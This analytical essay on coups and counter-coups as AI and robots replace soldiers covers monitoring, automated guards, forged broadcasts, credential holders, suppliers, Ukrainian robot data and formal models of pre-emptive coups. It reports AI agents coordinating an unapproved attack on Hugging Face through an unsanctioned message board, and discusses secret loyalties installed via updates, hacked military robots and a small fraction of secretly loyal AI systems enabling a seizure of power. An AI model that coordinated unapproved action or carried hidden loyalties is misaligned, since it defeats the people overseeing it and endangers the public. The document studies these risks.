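AI monitoring could make the first stage of a plot much harder. Suppose an officer thinks a coup would have a 90 per cent chance of success once it began, but that the system has a 15 per cent chance of exposing it beforehand. The plot's overall chance of success is then 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 per cent. If he will join only when that chance is at least 80 per cent, he refuses. Even a system that misses most plots could therefore deter some, although its false alarms would still cause the ruler trouble.

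Another officer hears about the coup only when tanks are already in the streets, so he no longer has to worry about discovery. He sees the full 90 per cent and joins. Monitoring deters the people who start coups much more than those who join late, and the late joiners often decide the outcome.

The ruler also has to choose whether to publicise what he finds. If he announces that he has arrested forty officers for plotting, other officers learn that conspirators get caught, but also that at least forty of their colleagues may have wanted him gone. Keeping the arrests secret hides this from them but deters fewer people.

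Good information also doesn't help a ruler who gets it too late. According to MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016), Erdoğan, his ministers and the intelligence services learned of the 2016 coup attempt at the same time as ordinary citizens, after it had begun. AI monitoring might have given them several hours' warning.

The ruler could also use AI to block the plotters' messages. Shutting down the whole network would be risky, because his supporters need to communicate too. If an automatic system had cut off Turkey's networks at the first sign of trouble, Erdoğan could not have made his video call. A shutdown can also help plotters who have already announced their victory, because officers who hear no reply may take the silence as proof that the announcement is true.

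A more selective system might cut off only the plotters' communications, but it would have to know who they were. It would also have little effect on officers who had agreed in advance what to do. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad and could not easily respond. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken the main state buildings. The officers around a new ruler have already carried out one coup, so they may need just as little discussion to carry out another.

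### Forces that do not wait to see who is winning

An automated guard would hinder coordination among officers more directly than monitoring does. If everybody else stands aside, a coup with a 90 per cent chance of success would have only a 45 per cent chance once the ruler has a robot guard that always defends him and beats half of the attacks it faces. That is well below the officers' threshold for joining, so few would take part, and the guard might never have to fight.

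This would weaken the mechanism considerably, even in a mixed force where most soldiers are still human, but only if officers believed in the guard and knew that their colleagues did too. A secret guard would deter nobody, so the ruler would want to display it, which would give plotters an obvious target. If they disabled the guard and showed the wreckage on television, officers' estimates might jump back to 90 per cent or higher, because the ruler would have lost the protection everyone was counting on.

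The guard's instructions matter as much as its strength. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that plotters might need only 10 per cent of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, if the other 90 per cent did nothing whenever it was unclear who was in charge. A government might choose that setting because it seemed a safe way to keep its machines out of politics. But if most of the machines stood aside, a small group could take over, just as it can when officers hesitate.

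Machines that always fought would remove one reason coups are rarely bloody. Officers often give up because they don't want to kill fellow soldiers, and plotters can count on this when they bluff. A guard without that reluctance could defeat a bluff, but it might also fire on soldiers who were about to surrender or had gone to the palace by mistake. Survivors from those units might then turn against a ruler they would otherwise have left alone.

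If AI replaced nearly all of the security forces, it would remove coordination through broadcasts, because no large group of officers would be left to watch television and change sides. The few people able to command or alter the machines would still have to guess what the others would do, but they could meet in one room and agree without capturing a radio station.

### What AI offers the plotters

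Plotters can use advanced AI too, unless only the ruler has access to it. It could help them plan which buildings to take and which commanders to approach. Davidson and colleagues also expect highly capable systems to be able to hack and take control of military robots. Plotters might need only to switch off the palace guard, since the other forces would wait to see which side was winning.

AI might even help officers find others willing to revolt. In principle, each officer could tell a program that he would act if nine others did, and the program would reveal the names to the group only after ten had promised the same. No officer would have to expose himself by speaking first. But officers would struggle to trust such a program, because the ruler's security service would have a strong reason to offer one to identify plotters.

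Forgery is a more immediate danger, because a forged message has to deceive people for only a few hours. Plotters could send a brigade an order in its commander's voice, or broadcast a fake video of the ruler resigning or a respected general endorsing the coup. In Singh's account, a general who appears on television is credible because appearing puts him in danger. A general shown in a forged video has risked nothing, so once officers know that such videos are easy to make, a real appearance will persuade them less.

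This would hurt the ruler too, because his officers might dismiss a genuine video call like Erdoğan's as a fake. Orbach predicted in 2017 that each side in future coups would try to make the other's news look false, and AI makes it easier to believe that real news is fake. The ruler could also forge a video of the plotters surrendering, much as Yeltsin's side spread stories of desertion.

The resulting confusion would favour whichever side only needed other officers to stay where they were. This is usually the ruler until the plotters take the palace, because officers who think a coup has a 50 per cent chance of success will not join it. Once the plotters hold the ruler prisoner, the confusion helps them instead, because his rescuers now have to take the risk.

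A ruler could protect orders with digital signatures, codes that let a machine check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Signatures would stop most forged orders to an automated force, but not false broadcasts aimed at people. Anyone who stole the key could also issue orders that the machines could not distinguish from real ones, whereas a human officer who received a suspicious order might call a friend at headquarters to check it.

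### Whether copies of one AI would defect together

Human soldiers usually change sides unevenly. One battalion may join a revolt while another waits until evening and a third never joins, because their officers differ in their loyalties and in how much persuasion they need. A ruler can notice the first defections and respond. In Tokyo in 1936, the generals had several days to isolate the rebels and persuade their soldiers to leave.

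An automated army might give no such warning. Suppose it has 1,000 robots, each with a 2 per cent chance of disobeying in a crisis. If their failures are independent, about 20 will disobey, and the chance that more than half will do so is practically zero. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 run copies of the same model, which has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy disobey. The average number of disobedient robots is still 20, but the ruler now has a 98 per cent chance of complete obedience and a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole army at once.

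Whether he should prefer the second army depends on how well he could contain a few defections. If he could contain them, shared behaviour would make his position worse, because it would replace small failures with one he could not survive. If even a small defection would encourage human officers to join a revolt, he might prefer a 98 per cent chance of seeing none. A hidden instruction or a successful hack could have the same effect as an accidental flaw.

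In practice, copies of one model can behave differently if they have different information, tasks or earlier conversations. They might also communicate, and then disobedience could spread from one copy to others by persuasion, as well as arise from a flaw they share.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), written for the research organisation METR. The incident is relevant to whether AI systems can organise joint action that their owners have not approved. It provides no estimate of how often armed machines would revolt, because the agents were unarmed software and were not trying to depose anyone. Military robots would often need to exchange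 messages to fight together, which would also give them a channel for organising unapproved action. But Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A ruler could not rely on such refusals, but they suggest that disobedience might spread unevenly among AI systems too.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. A ruler who did this would be less likely to lose every machine to the same flaw. But if an order were disputed, some suppliers' systems might defend him while others stood aside. Any human officers still in the force would then have a reason to wait and see which side won.

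## Who controls the forces

A ruler can take just a few minutes to legally appoint a general to command an army, but the appointment has no practical effect until soldiers obey the general. In Pakistan in October 1999, soldiers refused to obey a newly appointed general.

### Pakistan, October 1999

When Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed General Pervez Musharraf as army chief on 12 October, he replaced him with Lieutenant General Ziauddin Butt, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency. The army's senior officers refused to take orders from Butt. Their troops seized Karachi airport, where the government was trying to keep Musharraf's plane from landing on its way back from Sri Lanka. Within 17 hours, as Sudduth recounts, the army controlled the country and had arrested both Sharif and Butt.

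Sharif was an elected prime minister, so his overthrow was a coup, not a counter-coup. But anyone who has just seized power also has to replace commanders he inherited, and his appointments may have as little effect as Sharif's appointment of Butt.

Sudduth uses the case to support an assumption in her model of purges. In the model, a purge of intensity c lowers the officers' later chance of carrying out a successful coup from p to p/(1 + c) but does not change their current chance. A purge with c = 1 would eventually cut a 50 per cent chance to 25 per cent. The effect is delayed because dismissed officers keep their influence over former subordinates for a time, and their replacements need time to learn whom they can rely on and whom to watch. Killing many officers would work faster, but Sudduth points out that a ruler can do this only if he already controls the secret police or a similar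 force.

In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, who promptly rebelled with his supporters in the army. Sudan suggests that a rebellion can also come long after the dismissal, since al-Atta could still call on armed men eight months after Nimeiry dismissed him. Pakistan is weaker evidence on this point because Butt lasted less than a day. Given a few months, he might have won control of the army, or its generals might never have accepted him.

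Suppose a new ruler inherits ten brigades whose commanders all follow the old army chief. He can put a reliable officer in charge of one brigade a week, and the old chief needs four brigades to overthrow him. The ruler is in danger for seven weeks, until the old chief has only three brigades left. This assumes each brigade accepts its new commander immediately. If a brigade's battalion commanders refuse to accept him, as the generals refused Butt, the ruler has to replace them too.

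Officers who would normally accept any lawful appointment may doubt that someone who took power illegally has the right to make appointments.

### The guardianship dilemma

Even an army that accepts its new commanders may be dangerous. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. One response is to keep the force weak. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, gives the example of the United States, which cut its army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War. It soon cut the force again, to 80 privates guarding stores at two forts, with no officer above the rank of captain. It made these cuts even though Britain, France and Spain all held territory nearby.

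In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that the usual reasoning overlooks the fact that a general who overthrows the ruler also inherits the ruler's enemies. If those enemies are strong enough, he may prefer to let someone else rule.

In their model, S is the strength of the army (its resources multiplied by the general's competence) and T is the strength of an outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion. The army defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). It defeats the ruler's own guards, whose strength counts as 1, with probability S/(S + 1). Being ruler is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. His expected gains are

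loyalty: b × S/(S + T)

coup: S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

so he stays loyal when

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

If S = 3, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 3.75. At a threat strength of 1, loyalty is worth about 0.23 to the general and a coup about 0.36, so he attempts the coup. At a threat strength of 6, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.05, so he stays loyal. The stronger threat lowers the value of both choices, but it lowers the coup's value more because the general takes the same loss from attempting it for a smaller chance of enjoying power.

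A ruler who knows the threat T can therefore choose an army that will stay loyal, though it may be too weak against the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev also think he should appoint the most competent general available and limit the general's resources, which contradicts Egorov and Sonin's case for a mediocre guard. The risk of a coup returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a threat of 6 might build an army of strength 3, and if the threat turns out to be 1, the general will use that army against him.

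This is less reassuring for a new ruler than for an established one. In the model, the ruler chooses the size of the army, but a new ruler inherits one, and McMahon and Slantchev themselves note that a government cannot disband its military overnight. He is also likely to rely on officers he distrusts to tell him about rebels and foreign armies.

The evidence on outside threats is mixed. McMahon and Slantchev cite one study that found coups less likely in countries involved in a war and another that found them less likely even in a crisis. But Sudduth, in *Who Punishes the Leader?*, reports that she and Bell earlier found coup attempts to be about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime.

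Part of the explanation may be the model's assumption that the general has the same chance of defeating the threat whether he serves the ruler or replaces him. Officers fighting a rebellion often think they are losing because of the ruler, so a stronger enemy gives them more reason to overthrow him. In Sierra Leone in 1992, Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers overthrew President Joseph Momoh, whose government had sent them without enough weapons, transport or pay to fight rebels. Damiba and Traoré both gave the insurgency in Burkina Faso as their reason for taking power.

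An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear a competent army mainly because it often survives a change of regime intact, rather than because it might stage a coup. Its officers can expect to keep their careers under the next government, so they have little reason to save the current one from an uprising.

### Setting one force against another

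A ruler who distrusts his army can build other armed forces outside its command, a practice called counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin used sixteen case studies and statistics from many countries to study whether this works. For a 2020 book, she used more than 2,200 sources to record how governments in 110 countries supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed their security forces over fifty years, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

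De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. One possible reason is that officers in separate forces rarely meet, so they find it hard to plot together. She concludes that a more important reason is that some soldiers have an incentive to resist. Members of a presidential guard or a militarised police force may expect new rulers to disband or demote them, so they fight when others would wait to see who was winning. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that twelve of the sixteen attempts she studied in detail failed, and that the threat of resistance explained the outcomes much better than coordination problems did.

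Counterbalancing does not make coup attempts rarer, however, and creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. Regular officers resent losing money and status to a rival force, and they may want to act before it becomes strong. The kind of force seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Individual cases don't always follow this pattern. Kwame Nkrumah's presidential guard in Ghana caused enough resentment that De Bruin treats it as a case where counterbalancing failed, and the army overthrew Nkrumah in 1966.

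A new guard can make coup attempts less likely to succeed but more likely to happen. Suppose a ruler faces a 6 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his annual risk of removal is 3 per cent. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first full year, his risk of removal that year rises to 3.6 per cent.

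| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Risk of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new guard | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Year after the guard's creation | 12% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Later years | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |

These figures are invented, but with similar figures a ruler would still be accepting more danger in the first year in return for more safety later. That is a bad trade for someone who has just seized power and may not last the year, though it would be a better one if he could start the new force while his opponents were still unable to organise. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), an article on how dictators split up their security forces without provoking the army, also treats timing as essential.

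New forces may not cause the extra attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. Other researchers disagree about how well counterbalancing works. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, holds that it also makes coups harder to attempt, because it takes resources from the army and obstructs coordination within it. Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he would have liked to see her results on coup success checked against other measures. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), writing on the Middle East and North Africa, argue that the best method of prevention depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers.

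De Bruin found that separate forces, kept as armed counterweights, also make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the 1965 attempt, which led to civil war. A counterweight may itself turn on the ruler, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023.

### Who could redirect or disable the machines

If Pakistan's army had consisted of machines, Butt's appointment could have taken effect at once. An administrator would have cancelled Musharraf's credentials (the passwords, secret keys or physical tokens that prove who is giving an order) and issued new ones to Butt. The machines would have had no loyalty to Musharraf. The ruler with ten brigades could likewise have replaced every commander in a minute instead of waiting seven weeks.

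But an administrator who preferred Musharraf could have cancelled Sharif's credentials just as quickly. Formal command of an automated army would therefore still not guarantee its obedience. A ruler might have the right to give every order and still depend on a technician who decided whose orders the machines accepted.

Several other groups would have some practical control over such a force. The table compares them with a human commander. Its numbers are rough guesses for a large automated army, and a small palace guard would need far fewer people.

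| Who | How many | Likely warning before they act | Time needed to act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human commander | Dozens | Some, because he holds a known post and has to recruit others | Hours or days | Lead his own troops, if they follow him |
| Holders of credentials | A few, or a few dozen | Little | Seconds or minutes | Redirect or stop every machine their credentials cover |
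| Developers who issue updates | Hundreds write software, but few can release it | Little, because updates are routine | Hours or days | Change how the whole force behaves |
| Operators of data centres and networks | Dozens or hundreds | Little | Minutes | Cut machines off from instructions or computing power |
| Maintenance crews | Hundreds or thousands | Some, because they have to reach the machines | Days or weeks for a large force | Disable machines a few at a time |
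| Intruders | Unknown | Perhaps none | Months to prepare, minutes to act | Whatever the access they steal allows |

The ruler would want very few people to hold credentials, but an army has to respond while he sleeps, travels or is ill. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to betray him. With five holders, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. With forty holders, it is about 55 per cent. If every important change needed two people's approval, the chance that at least two of the forty were willing would be about 19 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. A new ruler also inherits accounts that the previous government created, and he may not know about all of them.

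Developers can affect far more machines than any colonel can. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was an accident, but a deliberate change could spread the same way and install a secret loyalty instead of causing an obvious crash. A ruler could refuse all updates, but that would leave known faults for intruders to exploit. He could hire engineers to check each update, but he would have to trust them.

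The power of data-centre operators depends on where the AI runs. If robots rely on a distant data centre, its staff could stop a whole army by cutting the connection. Robots that carry their own AI would keep working without a connection, but the ruler might be unable to recall them if they were following a forged or outdated order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A usurper in a country without its own data centres might have to rely on foreign operators whom his police could not arrest.

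Maintenance crews most resemble ordinary soldiers, because there are many of them and they would have to coordinate to have much effect on a large force. They could still do great damage by leaving. In 2021, the withdrawal of American contractors left Afghanistan's air force struggling to keep its aircraft flying. At the palace, two or three mechanics might be enough to disable a dozen robots in one night.

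Intruders are the least like a human commander, because they need no position inside the state. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems by breaking into the network that managed them. Davidson and colleagues expect military robots to be hacked, and this could happen in a similar way. Foreign hackers acting alone would be carrying out an attack, not a coup, but they could sell or give their access to a plotter inside the government.

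#### Switching machines off and taking them over

Most of these people could disable machines more easily than redirect them. A network operator who can only switch off the machines guarding the palace cannot use them to rule the country. If human units remain, however, he can offer to switch the machines off for an hour so that a colonel's troops can attack the undefended ruler. In a mixed force, then, nearly everyone in the table is a possible partner in a counter-coup. Once machines have replaced almost all soldiers, only people who can redirect the machines can take power on their own, and there are probably far fewer of them.

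An administrator who can redirect the machines doesn't need followers. Musharraf's allies needed soldiers to carry out their orders, and some might have refused, as the generals refused to obey Butt. Nobody is in a position to refuse an administrator's order to a machine unless the designers have required a second approval. AI-run security would therefore remove the human disobedience that sometimes stops a plot against a ruler, as well as the disobedience that can overthrow him.

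An administrator who could act secretly and blame a malfunction if he failed would risk less than a general. In McMahon and Slantchev's formula, lowering the cost of a coup, c, from 0.2 in the earlier example to 0.05 raises the outside threat needed to keep him loyal from 3.75 to 24. The comparison is crude, because the administrator might value power differently or face better defences, but it suggests that a common enemy would do less to restrain people who could seize an army quietly.

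Like the armies in Paine's argument, the machines would survive a change of regime. They would work just as well for the next ruler, and the technicians might work for him too, since he would need their skills. A technician who expected to keep his job whoever won would have little reason to take risks for the current ruler. Job security is a weaker motive than a general's ambition, but it might be enough to make him ignore a warning on the night of a coup.

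### One supplier or several

The simplest way to remove rival commanders would be to run every armed machine on a single system under one person's command. No second force could then move against the ruler, but a plotter who captured the system would control all the machines, and no force would remain to resist him.

Buying machines from several independent suppliers would limit the damage if one supplier's system were captured. It would also bring back separate forces, which protect a ruler only if some of them fight the others. Suppose each supplier's system has an independent 5 per cent chance of being captured in a year.

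| Arrangement | When the ruler falls | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| One system | A plotter captures it | 5% |
| Three systems, and those still loyal fight for the ruler | Plotters capture at least two | 0.7% |
| Three systems, and the others stand aside when command is in doubt | Plotters capture at least one | 14.3% |

With three suppliers, the ruler could be about seven times safer than with one, or almost three times less safe, depending entirely on what the other systems do when one is captured. They might stand aside because they could not tell a captured system from a loyal one.

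De Bruin's results make this problem look serious. She found that counterbalancing works mainly by making members of the rival force fear for their own future under new rulers, not by keeping officers apart. Dividing an AI force among suppliers might therefore not have the same effect. A robot has no salary or career to protect, so its designers would have to instruct it to resist coups and specify how to recognise one. The suppliers' employees might fear losing their contract if the ruler fell, and so have some reason to help him, but they could equally sell their services to whoever replaced him.

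Robots would not resent a rival supplier's robots, so a new automated force need not provoke existing ones the way a new militia provokes an army. Any resentment would come from people, such as displaced officers or people at a company that had lost business. A fight could still last longer if each supplier's machines had orders to resist the others. Two human units may agree to stop shooting once one is clearly winning, but machines would stop only if someone had given them rules for doing so or still had the authority to call them off.

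Suppliers are also less independent than their names suggest. Their systems might use the same chips or communications network, or take orders from the same government office. If the example includes a 3 per cent yearly chance that a plotter captures something all three systems share, the ruler's risk rises from 0.7 to about 3.7 per cent, even if the loyal systems always fight. This removes most of the benefit of having three suppliers.

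#### Would a usurper keep several suppliers?

Davidson and colleagues recommend using several suppliers of military AI and limiting how much of it one person can direct, to protect society from people trying to seize power. They acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on his way to power, but say he could not remove all of them by himself. They add that safeguards might keep the opportunity from arising at all.

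A usurper would want to abolish the limit on one person's command, because it restricts him as much as any rival. But having several suppliers would also protect him from an engineer or executive who captured one system. He might therefore keep them all and make each answer directly to him, as past dictators have kept an army, a guard and a secret police that reported to them separately.

A ruler would find it hard to run security forces that use AI systems from several suppliers. If he gave orders to each system personally, he would have to judge conflicting reports during a crisis, and no one would be authorised to act while he slept. If he set up an office to coordinate the systems, its staff could direct all of them, and a plotter would need to capture only that office. If he divided the work among several deputies, each would command a force of his own, and the ruler would have to worry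 about rival commanders again.

The usurper's relations with his AI suppliers might not last either. He would have chosen neither the companies nor their staff. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that rebel leaders who win long wars can make credible bargains with their commanders because they fought together. The usurper would have no such history with a software company, so the two would have to rely on a contract.

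Some suppliers might also refuse to serve the usurper. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI companies build their terms of service into the technology, so that a government cannot simply ignore them. A company that had done this could withdraw its system after an illegal seizure of power. The usurper would therefore want to replace the suppliers most able to refuse his orders. But if he dropped suppliers without replacing them, he would be more vulnerable if someone captured the remaining ones.

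## The period in which AI replaces human forces

Before machines can guard a ruler, he has to obtain them, test them and decide who commands them, and human officers remain armed in the meantime. The fourth premise of the argument for AI-run security leaves out this period, because it requires the machines to be working already when the ruler is in most danger. Whether that is realistic depends partly on the technology and partly on what officers do when they realize they will be replaced.

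### What machines did in 2026

The best evidence comes from Ukraine, whose army is short of soldiers and uses ground robots on a large scale. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August.

Ukraine uses its ground robots mostly for transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one brigade with its own robot battalion, about 95 per cent of ground-robot tasks were supply or evacuation, and only 2 per cent were combat. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) also concludes that ground robots currently suit support work best. Jamming, limited endurance and operators' workload still restrict their use in combat.

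Armed machines have had some striking successes in Ukraine. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ukrainian troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. But a new ruler has to defend the building he is in, against attackers who may wear the same uniform as his guards. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* points out that Ukraine still needs soldiers to hold ground and clear buildings in towns.

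Even robots that fight alone depend on people nearby. In late 2025 a robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it, but Robot Today's *Future warfare* notes that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. A robot guarding a palace would fire less often, but somebody would still have to charge and repair it. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes workshops inside Ukrainian brigades where ten to twelve people make spare parts and change the robots' software when Russia finds a new way to jam them.

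The operators matter most for a ruler who fears a coup. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Each additional drone generally needs another operator. A ruler who replaced his guards with remotely controlled robots would therefore still depend on the loyalty of the people operating them.

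The ruler could easily afford the machines. TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* (2026) puts the price of a ground robot with a heavy machine gun at about $50,000, so a hundred would cost about $5 million. With one operator per robot and three shifts a day, they would need 300 operators. A developer quoted by TechRadar says the operators could sit 50 kilometres away. That distance would protect them from an attack on the palace but make them harder for the ruler to watch.

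None of these figures covers police or prison work, which a new ruler also needs. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot in January 2026, but they did so by choice, and someone still had to search, feed and guard them. An officer who locks himself in his flat to avoid arrest will not follow a robot to a cell. Police have tried robots for simpler jobs, with limited success. New York's police put a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, sent officers to accompany it, and withdrew it within months.

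The United States has further to go than Ukraine. Its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, with new career paths for the people who will run its systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The command will probably not exist for another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon has only begun to use ground robots more widely, and Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. If the richest army in the world needs a year to set up a headquarters, a colonel who has just seized power in a poor country is unlikely to automate his forces in his first months, and Damiba held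 power for only eight.

### How quickly machines could do the rest

Ukrainian commanders expect rapid but partial replacement. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, whom the Lowy Institute cites, has argued that units that use ground robots heavily could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026. He thinks the reduction could eventually reach 80 per cent, but gives no date.

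The supply of robots may limit how quickly AI can replace human forces. Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* ("An army of robots", 2026), an Israeli news report, says that moving most front-line supply work to ground robots would require 150,000 to 200,000 of them a year. Ukraine contracted 25,000 in the first half of 2026, and its president wants industry to produce 50,000 by the end of the year. The Modern War Institute article predicts that robots will take over some of the most dangerous missions but will not replace infantry.

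Earlier forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, recalls predicting in 2018 that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century. Ukraine reached that number more than twenty years early. However, most of its robots carry supplies, and a country could own many more of them and still need soldiers to guard its ministries.

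Near-total replacement would need the much more capable AI that Davidson and colleagues describe. In April 2025, when they wrote, many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. Davidson and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date ranged from 2047 to 2116 depending on how the question defined this milestone. Company heads have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and the survey is old for such a fast-moving field. Neither forecast includes the extra time an army would need to buy robots, test them and learn to rely on them.

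For a particular ruler, the delay between seizing power and having working machines of his own matters more than the date the technology arrives. If he could buy a reliable autonomous guard, he might protect his palace within weeks. Replacing an army of tens of thousands would probably still take years, and the soldiers would know they were being replaced.

### Striking before it is too late

Officers who expect AI forces to replace them have to decide whether to attempt a counter-coup before those forces arrive. Sudduth's model of purges centers on a similar choice. It has two periods and treats the officers as one player.

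1. The ruler chooses how much effort, c, to put into weakening the officers. Any effort above zero costs him k.
2. The officers either attempt a coup at once, which succeeds with chance p1, or wait.
3. If they wait, their chance of success becomes p2/(1 + c). Here p2 is the chance they would have had later if the ruler had left them alone.
4. The ruler offers them a share of money and other resources. They accept it or attempt a coup with their reduced chance.

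Holding power without a fight is worth 1. A coup destroys some of that value, so its winner gets a smaller amount, π, and the loser gets nothing. A coup now is therefore worth p1 × π to the officers. If they wait, the ruler offers just enough to make a later coup not worth attempting, which is π × p2/(1 + c). They strike now when

p1 > p2/(1 + c)

so the most they will tolerate is

c = p2/p1 − 1

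The ruler does best by going exactly to this limit if the cost k is at most π × (p2 − p1), the amount he saves by offering the officers less.

Unlike the allies in Svolik's model, these officers see every move the ruler makes. If p1 is greater than p2, they expect to become weaker whatever the ruler does, so they strike at once even if he makes no move against them.

#### An AI force in the model

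Sudduth's model is about dismissing officers. Treating an automated force as a very large c extends the model to AI, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that officers have a 10 per cent chance of success now (p1 = 0.10) and would have a 30 per cent chance later (p2 = 0.30). They will tolerate c = 0.30/0.10 − 1 = 2. Let π be 0.8.

| Effort to weaken the officers | Their later chance | Value to them of waiting | Value to them of striking now | Their choice |
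|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 30% | 0.24 | 0.08 | Wait |
| A limited purge (c = 2) | 10% | 0.08 | 0.08 | Wait, but only just |
| An AI force (c = 9) | 3% | 0.024 | 0.08 | Strike first |

The AI force would make the ruler almost safe if he could get it into service. The officers can see this, so they attack while they still have a 10 per cent chance of winning. The ruler will probably win, but on average he ends up worse off than if he had done nothing. Doing nothing leaves him with 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, while trying to introduce the AI force leaves him with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, before he pays for any machines. The limited purge would have left him with 0.92, less its cost.

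Suppose AI already guards the ruler on his first day and cuts the officers' present chance to 2 per cent. They will tolerate c up to 0.30/0.02 − 1 = 14. If he then installs the force with c = 9, their later chance is 3 per cent, which is better than 2 per cent, so they wait.

That conclusion depends on p2 staying at 30 per cent, which assumes that the officers expect to find a way round the first guard. If the guard cut p2 by the same proportion as p1, to 6 per cent, the most they would tolerate would again be 2. They would then strike against the larger force, but with only a 2 per cent chance of success. The guard therefore protects the ruler in both cases, because the officers either wait or attempt a coup that would almost certainly fail.

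The case in which p1 is greater than p2 may be more worrying for rulers. Officers might come to believe that AI will make them replaceable within a few years, regardless of who is in charge or what machines he has ordered so far. They would then expect to lose power even if the ruler did nothing, so his promise never to replace them would be worth little. In the model, such officers strike while they can, so a ruler might face a pre-emptive coup before he had ordered any machines.

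#### Pre-emptive coups in practice

Officers have moved against leaders over much milder threats than being replaced by robots. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, but Sudduth recounts that Amin kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. Amin was a former partner who had helped Obote take full powers five years earlier, though it is debatable whether a coup so much later counts as a counter-coup. When Musharraf was dismissed in Pakistan and Mané in Guinea-Bissau, their supporters responded in the same way.

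These cases show that officers sometimes strike first, but not that they usually do. Many rulers have weakened their officers without provoking a coup, and Sudduth wrote her earlier article to explain how. *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (Sudduth 2017) finds that rulers become less likely to begin coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, because the measures themselves could provoke one. Past rulers may therefore have avoided many pre-emptive coups by not taking such measures. If rulers treat automation in the same way, those at the highest risk of a coup will be the most afraid to order AI guards, even though they need them most.

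### What the model leaves out

In the model, officers whose coup fails get nothing but are not punished. If they also face a punishment of size F, a coup with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 0.08 − 0.9F, which is negative when F is greater than about 0.09. Officers who risk a firing squad would therefore rather wait, even if they will have no power later. They might still strike if they expected the ruler to imprison or kill them after the machines arrived, because waiting would also be dangerous. A new ruler could thus make a pre-emptive coup less likely by offering the officers he replaces a safe retirement, provided they believed him.

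#### Paying officers to accept replacement

The ruler could also pay officers before AI replaces them. Sudduth calls this a useful extension of her model for cases when officers are temporarily strong. She also cites political scientist Robert Powell's finding that such bargains break down when power shifts far and fast enough.

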